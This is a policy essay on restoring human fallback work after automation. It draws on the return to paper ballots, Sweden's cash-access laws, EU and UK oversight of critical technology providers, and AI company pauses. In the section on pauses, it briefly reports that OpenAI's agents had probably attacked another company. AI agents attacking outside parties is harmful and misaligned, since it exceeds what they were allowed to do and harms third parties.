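In the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials argued over punch-card ballots that voters had not fully punched. Congress responded in 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which phased out punch cards and lever machines. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, many states then bought direct-recording electronic (DRE) machines, which are touchscreens that store votes in computer memory. Some also printed each voter's choices on paper, but many did not, so officials had no independent record to recount if the memory was wrong.

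Some counties soon went back to paper ballots. The New York Sun's *Record Number of U.S. Voters To Use Paper Ballots* describes an Associated Press survey from before the 2008 election, which found that the share of registered voters in places that relied mainly on electronic machines had fallen from a peak of 44% in 2006 to 36%. Thousands of touchscreens from a $3 billion federal plan to modernize voting were already sitting unused in warehouses because officials feared hackers and were tired of technical faults.

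Progress then slowed. Use of paperless machines fell by only 3% between 2008 and 2016, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission's *EAVS Deep Dive Election Technology* (2018). The Brennan Center credits the 2016 election, when Russia attacked election systems, with reviving the effort to replace paperless machines.

Estimates quoted on the Election Law Blog put the share of votes with a paper record at 82% in 2016 and 93% in 2020. For 2024, the Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024* estimated that nearly 99% of registered voters lived in places with a paper record, and projected that only three states would still use paperless machines. The 2024 figure counts registered voters instead of votes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

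More voting by mail explains part of the rise, because mail ballots are on paper. The MIT Election Lab (2025) found that mail voting rose from 21% of voters in 2016 to 43% in 2020, during the pandemic, then dropped to 29% in 2024. Paper coverage stayed high after that drop, so new equipment must account for much of the lasting gain.

States and local governments choose and buy voting equipment, and federal grants often helped them replace it. The public therefore paid for both the touchscreens and their replacements. Replacing the touchscreens took about 18 years from their peak in 2006, or eight years from the alarm raised in 2016.

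Much of the country still voted on paper. In 2016, about 61% of jurisdictions used optical scanners, which read marks on paper ballots, and the Pew Research Center found that 47% of registered voters lived in places that used only these scanners. A county giving up touchscreens could therefore buy equipment that neighboring counties already knew how to run.

Staffing was not a serious obstacle either. The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Report* (2025) counts more than 770,000 poll workers in the 2024 general election, of whom 15.5%, or about 119,000, were new to the job. An election could not use that many beginners if the work took years to learn.

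### What the voting case shows about AI

American election offices brought back a paper record that people can check, without going back to counting by hand. Scanners still count most paper ballots, and some voters still make their choices on a screen. *Methods for on-site voting are shifting back to paper ballots* (Clark, 2020) describes ballot-marking devices, which show the ballot electronically and then print a paper version that people can read. A trade that kept its AI systems but restored human checking would be making a similar change.

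Going back was also easier for one county than it would be for one freight broker. Voters in one county can use paper while those in the next use touchscreens, so the network effect was weak and a county could switch without waiting for a critical share of others. However, doubts about one paperless county can cast doubt on a national result, and this externality is a good argument for federal money. The case shows that shared alarm and outside funding can get thousands of separate offices to go back, but it is little evidence about firms whose customers will deal only with machines.

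The Netherlands' return to paper voting was faster and more complete. Machines recorded roughly nine in ten Dutch votes in 2006, when campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with a machine. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007, and in May 2008 it chose paper ballots and red pencils, with poll workers again counting by hand. National rules covered every municipality, so one decision could switch them all back.

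In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting machines in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional, because citizens without technical knowledge could not check the essential steps of the election. About two million people had voted on the machines, but most Germans had never stopped using paper. The court let the 2005 result stand and did not rule out all future voting machines.

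The German argument depends on whether citizens can check a decision, so it could apply to AI even where AI makes fewer mistakes than people. It fits courts and elections well, but freight much less so, because a customer mostly cares whether the load arrives.

A voting machine records a choice that a voter has already made, whereas a broker's AI system makes the choice itself. Marking a ballot takes no training, but people who once arranged freight or read medical scans can lose the skill. Touchscreens without a printer never came to provide the independent evidence for a recount that paper did, but AI keeps improving. If a return from AI took eight years, the systems might improve so much in that time that firms no longer wanted to leave them.

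### Cash in Sweden

Cash has a strong network effect. A shop has little reason to accept it if few customers carry it, and customers carry less if shops refuse it. Shops also need somewhere to deposit their takings and get change. The Swedish government's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), a bill to keep cash working, warns that every part of this circuit has to function.

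In Sweden, the share of people who paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from about 40% fifteen years ago to 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, according to the central bank's *Payments Report 2026*. Around one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused. Shops were free to refuse cash under freedom of contract, as the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, explains in *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*

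Banks had moved away from cash as well. The six large banks with a legal duty to provide cash services do so through Bankomat, a company that banks own jointly, rather than at their own branches. The number of bank counters where shops can deposit takings fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024.

Parliament set rules in two stages.

| In force | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Six large banks | Places to withdraw cash within 25 km of all but 0.3% of the population, and to deposit takings within 25 km of all but 1.22% |
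| July 2026 | The same banks | Places for consumers to deposit cash, and suitable services for businesses that need change or have takings to deposit |
| July 2026 | Food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts | Accept cash, with exceptions |

The 2026 duty on shops mostly preserves what they already do. In a trade association's survey, 97% of grocery retailers already took cash, and the inquiry behind the bill found no pharmacy that refused it. The government therefore expected no extra cost for these businesses, though it thought banks would pay somewhat more to provide change and take deposits. Making thousands of shops restore a system they had abandoned would have cost much more, which is a good reason to protect an older method before it disappears.

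The law is also weak. A shop can refuse cash if accepting it would endanger staff or cost so much that the shop would have to close, and it can refuse a single payment for any acceptable reason. cash.ch's *Rolle rückwärts?* reports that there is no plan to punish violations and that some shops have said they will not comply. Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) describes retailers' complaints about who has to pay, and mentions a shop that is exempt from the duty after robberies.

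A breakdown in 2025 tested the earlier rules. Bankomat took over transporting cash to its own machines, and at times between May and September up to 30% of them were out of service. Some counties had only one or a few working machines, according to the Riksbank, yet the banks still met the legal target for withdrawals. One reason is that ICA supermarkets count as withdrawal points, although only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only if the till has enough. The same rules would let the banks remove 838 machines from the three largest cities. The target measures distance to a cash point, which is a poor guide to how much cash people could get in an emergency.

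In a 2024 survey for Bankomat, 83% of Swedes wanted cash to remain available, but few use it. People can consistently want cash without using it, because each of them benefits if it exists during a power cut but would rather someone else kept the system going in the meantime. Paying by card also creates an externality, because it makes accepting cash slightly less worthwhile for the shop.

### Why keeping cash differs from returning to it

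Sweden hasn't reversed its move to digital payments. Cash use halved between 2023 and 2025, when the banks' duty was already in force. The evidence suggests that a law can keep some of an older system alive, but gives no sign that people will return to it in normal times.

Keeping cash in use helps criminals launder money, so the Riksbank recommends a limit of 10,000 kronor on cash purchases in shops. Sweden's financial supervisor opposed the duty on shops to accept cash and argued that easier digital tools would do more for some of the people who still depend on it. The Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, also advised against the duty.

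Another response to outages is to make the newer method sturdier. In October 2025 the Riksbank and payment companies agreed to make card payments for food, medicine and fuel possible during internet failures. They aimed to cover disruptions of up to seven days and set a target date of July 1, 2026. A firm that delegates to AI could similarly keep an older model on its own computers. That would protect it if the vendor's service went down, but not if both models had the same fault or customers wanted a person to decide.

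Cash is a closer parallel to AI than voting machines are in one respect, because digital payments kept improving while the law tried to preserve the alternative. But cash is a much simpler fallback than doing an AI's work by hand. A cashier who has not handled banknotes for a year can still count change, so Sweden mainly has to maintain machines, vehicles and depots. Someone who arranges one shipment in twenty by hand and leaves the rest to AI might keep up with routine loads but forget how to deal with unusual ones.

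### How financial regulation separates firms from the system

Financial regulators already treat one firm's ability to leave a supplier and a sector's dependence on that supplier as separate problems. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A bank must be able to move such a service to another supplier or bring it back in-house without disrupting its business.

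DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of technology providers that matter to the whole financial system. The authorities identify these providers partly by combining each firm's register of technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*).

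Firms' own fallback plans are not enough because many firms may need them on the same day. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, says the UK has a similar regime because so many firms rely on these third parties that one failure could hit several firms or markets at once. Banks may all be planning to use the same spare capacity at another cloud company, just as brokers may all be counting on the same dispatchers.

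Early data support the concern. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). EU regulators described the risk as highly interconnected.

| Regime | Date | Companies designated |
|---|---|---|
| EU | November 2025 | 19, including European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg |
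| UK | July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| UK | November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The UK has designated nine critical third parties, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Several of them sell AI services, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. British oversight covers only those of a company's services that matter to the whole financial system, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) states that financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises these firms to keep reviewing their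 exit arrangements.

These regimes would do little by themselves to restore human work, since a bank can comply by changing vendors. Supervisors mainly want the service to keep running, and that focus could even make firms more comfortable letting staff go.

The European Banking Authority's September 2026 guidelines on services other than technology come closer to addressing reversal. They call for supervisors as well as firms to monitor dependence on the same suppliers, and they are meant to stop financial firms from becoming "empty shells", according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*. A bank that had outsourced all its expertise would be such a shell. Most of this carries over from the 2019 version, and the new guidelines still had no start date in late November, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026).

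Oversight has practical limits too. The UK rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until July 2026, and HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation to take about six months. The EU planned to start with roughly 30 supervisors for its 19 companies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers.

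The combined register is the most useful part to copy for AI. Firms could list each important task they delegate, the AI system that does it, and the people who would take over. A supervisor could then check whether firms rely on the same backup staff.

### Pauses at AI companies

AI companies also face a coordination problem when they consider pausing development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A broker that won't return to dispatchers while its rivals keep using AI reasons the same way.

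OpenAI nevertheless paused some training on its own in August. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Competition evidently did not prevent this short pause. But pausing for two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology for good, and OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had probably attacked another company.

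Both cases concern the development of new models. OpenAI's customers could use its existing systems throughout the pause, so no firm had to give work back to people. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether those customers could manage without AI.

### Matching each measure to an obstacle

A measure is worth paying for only if it removes the obstacle that is actually preventing a return.

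| Measure | Obstacle it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common switch date | No firm wants to return first | Every firm recruits at the same time |
| Human-run channel kept open by law | Firms without AI lose business | Trading partners run two systems |
| Shared reserve of trained staff | Firms let their fallback stock shrink | Wages and practice in years without an emergency |
| Sector-wide drill | Firms count the same people as backup | Lost output during the drill |
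| Minimum human participation | People lose skills through lack of practice | Worse or dearer work where AI is better |

A common date works well when everyone is willing and able to switch. Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967. The freight brokers would need a date about eight years away to have time to train enough dispatchers.

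If brokers could gain by delegating again after the date, they would also need a lasting rule or an automation tax to stop them. If AI had become clearly better than dispatchers by then, the organizer should cancel the return. Publishing the grounds for cancelling in advance might make the date less believable, but it would reduce the risk of forcing a whole trade into a worse method.

A human-run channel protects firms that return before the others. A broker that is the only one to go back to dispatchers earns 6 less than it would if the whole trade had returned. Suppose a law made customers accept telephone bids, and this always restored at least half of that 6. With a switching cost of 1, the critical share would fall from 42% to 33%, the same drop as if switching were free. If the law always restored at least three quarters, the critical share would be about 8%.

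The law would have to give people a real chance of winning business. A customer could technically accept telephone bids but answer them only after its machines had booked every good load. The Swedish distance target failed in a similar way, since banks met it while many people couldn't get cash. A regulator should measure how much work goes through the human channel and how long customers take to respond. Where one company's product sets the standard, as RealPage's did for many landlords, changing that product may be cheaper than supervising every firm.

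Each broker hopes to hire someone else's dispatchers in an emergency. Shared reserves address this problem. A levy on all brokers could pay people who do other jobs to return regularly and practise dispatching. If one of these dispatchers costs 3 a year and would be worth 50 in an emergency, the reserve pays for itself when the yearly chance of an emergency is above 6%. If the dispatcher would be worth only 25, perhaps because AI failures had become shorter, the chance would have to be above 12%.

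American poll workers are close to a reserve of this kind, but they get regular practice from scheduled elections, while emergency dispatchers might wait ten years to be called up. The reserve would also need rules about who gets staff first, because brokers would all ask at once.

Drills are the best way to find out whether such plans would work. They would reveal when several firms were counting on the same backup staff, which the capacity benchmarks RAND recommends could miss if each organization assessed only itself. Sweden discovered weaknesses in its cash system during a real breakdown, and a planned test could have found some of them with less inconvenience. If brokers worked without AI on four of 250 working days and handled two thirds of their usual loads on those days, they would lose about 0.5% of their annual output.

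A drill in a hospital could hurt patients, so staff should start with simulated cases or have the AI system check their work. Drills also don't add dispatchers or radiologists. A sector that holds one every year but never fixes the problems it finds will only learn more precisely how hard it would be to go back to working without AI.

Rules that require a minimum of human participation keep people in practice, but they can do the most direct harm. Suppose AI misses 2% of tumors and a radiologist working alone misses 5%. If a rule made radiologists read a tenth of scans alone, then among 10,000 patients with tumors, they would miss 30 more tumors than AI would. A better rule would require radiologists to record a diagnosis before AI checks it, which would preserve much of the practice and catch many of the misses.

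The required share of unaided work also has to be large enough to help. In Park and colleagues' simulation, a 20% requirement was too low to prevent most of the loss when AI was highly capable. Requiring a person to approve each AI decision could achieve even less, since people can approve decisions without doing any of the work. Firms would also have a reason to assign the easiest cases for unaided work, so the rule should require random selection where that is safe.

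These measures differ so much in cost that a regulator shouldn't adopt all of them in every sector. A register and an occasional drill are cheap enough for many sectors, and keeping an existing telephone line or staffed counter usually costs less than reopening one later. Paid reserves and compulsory human work are easier to justify for hospitals and payment systems, where a few days without a working alternative could do serious harm, than for freight, where a delayed load is usually only an inconvenience.
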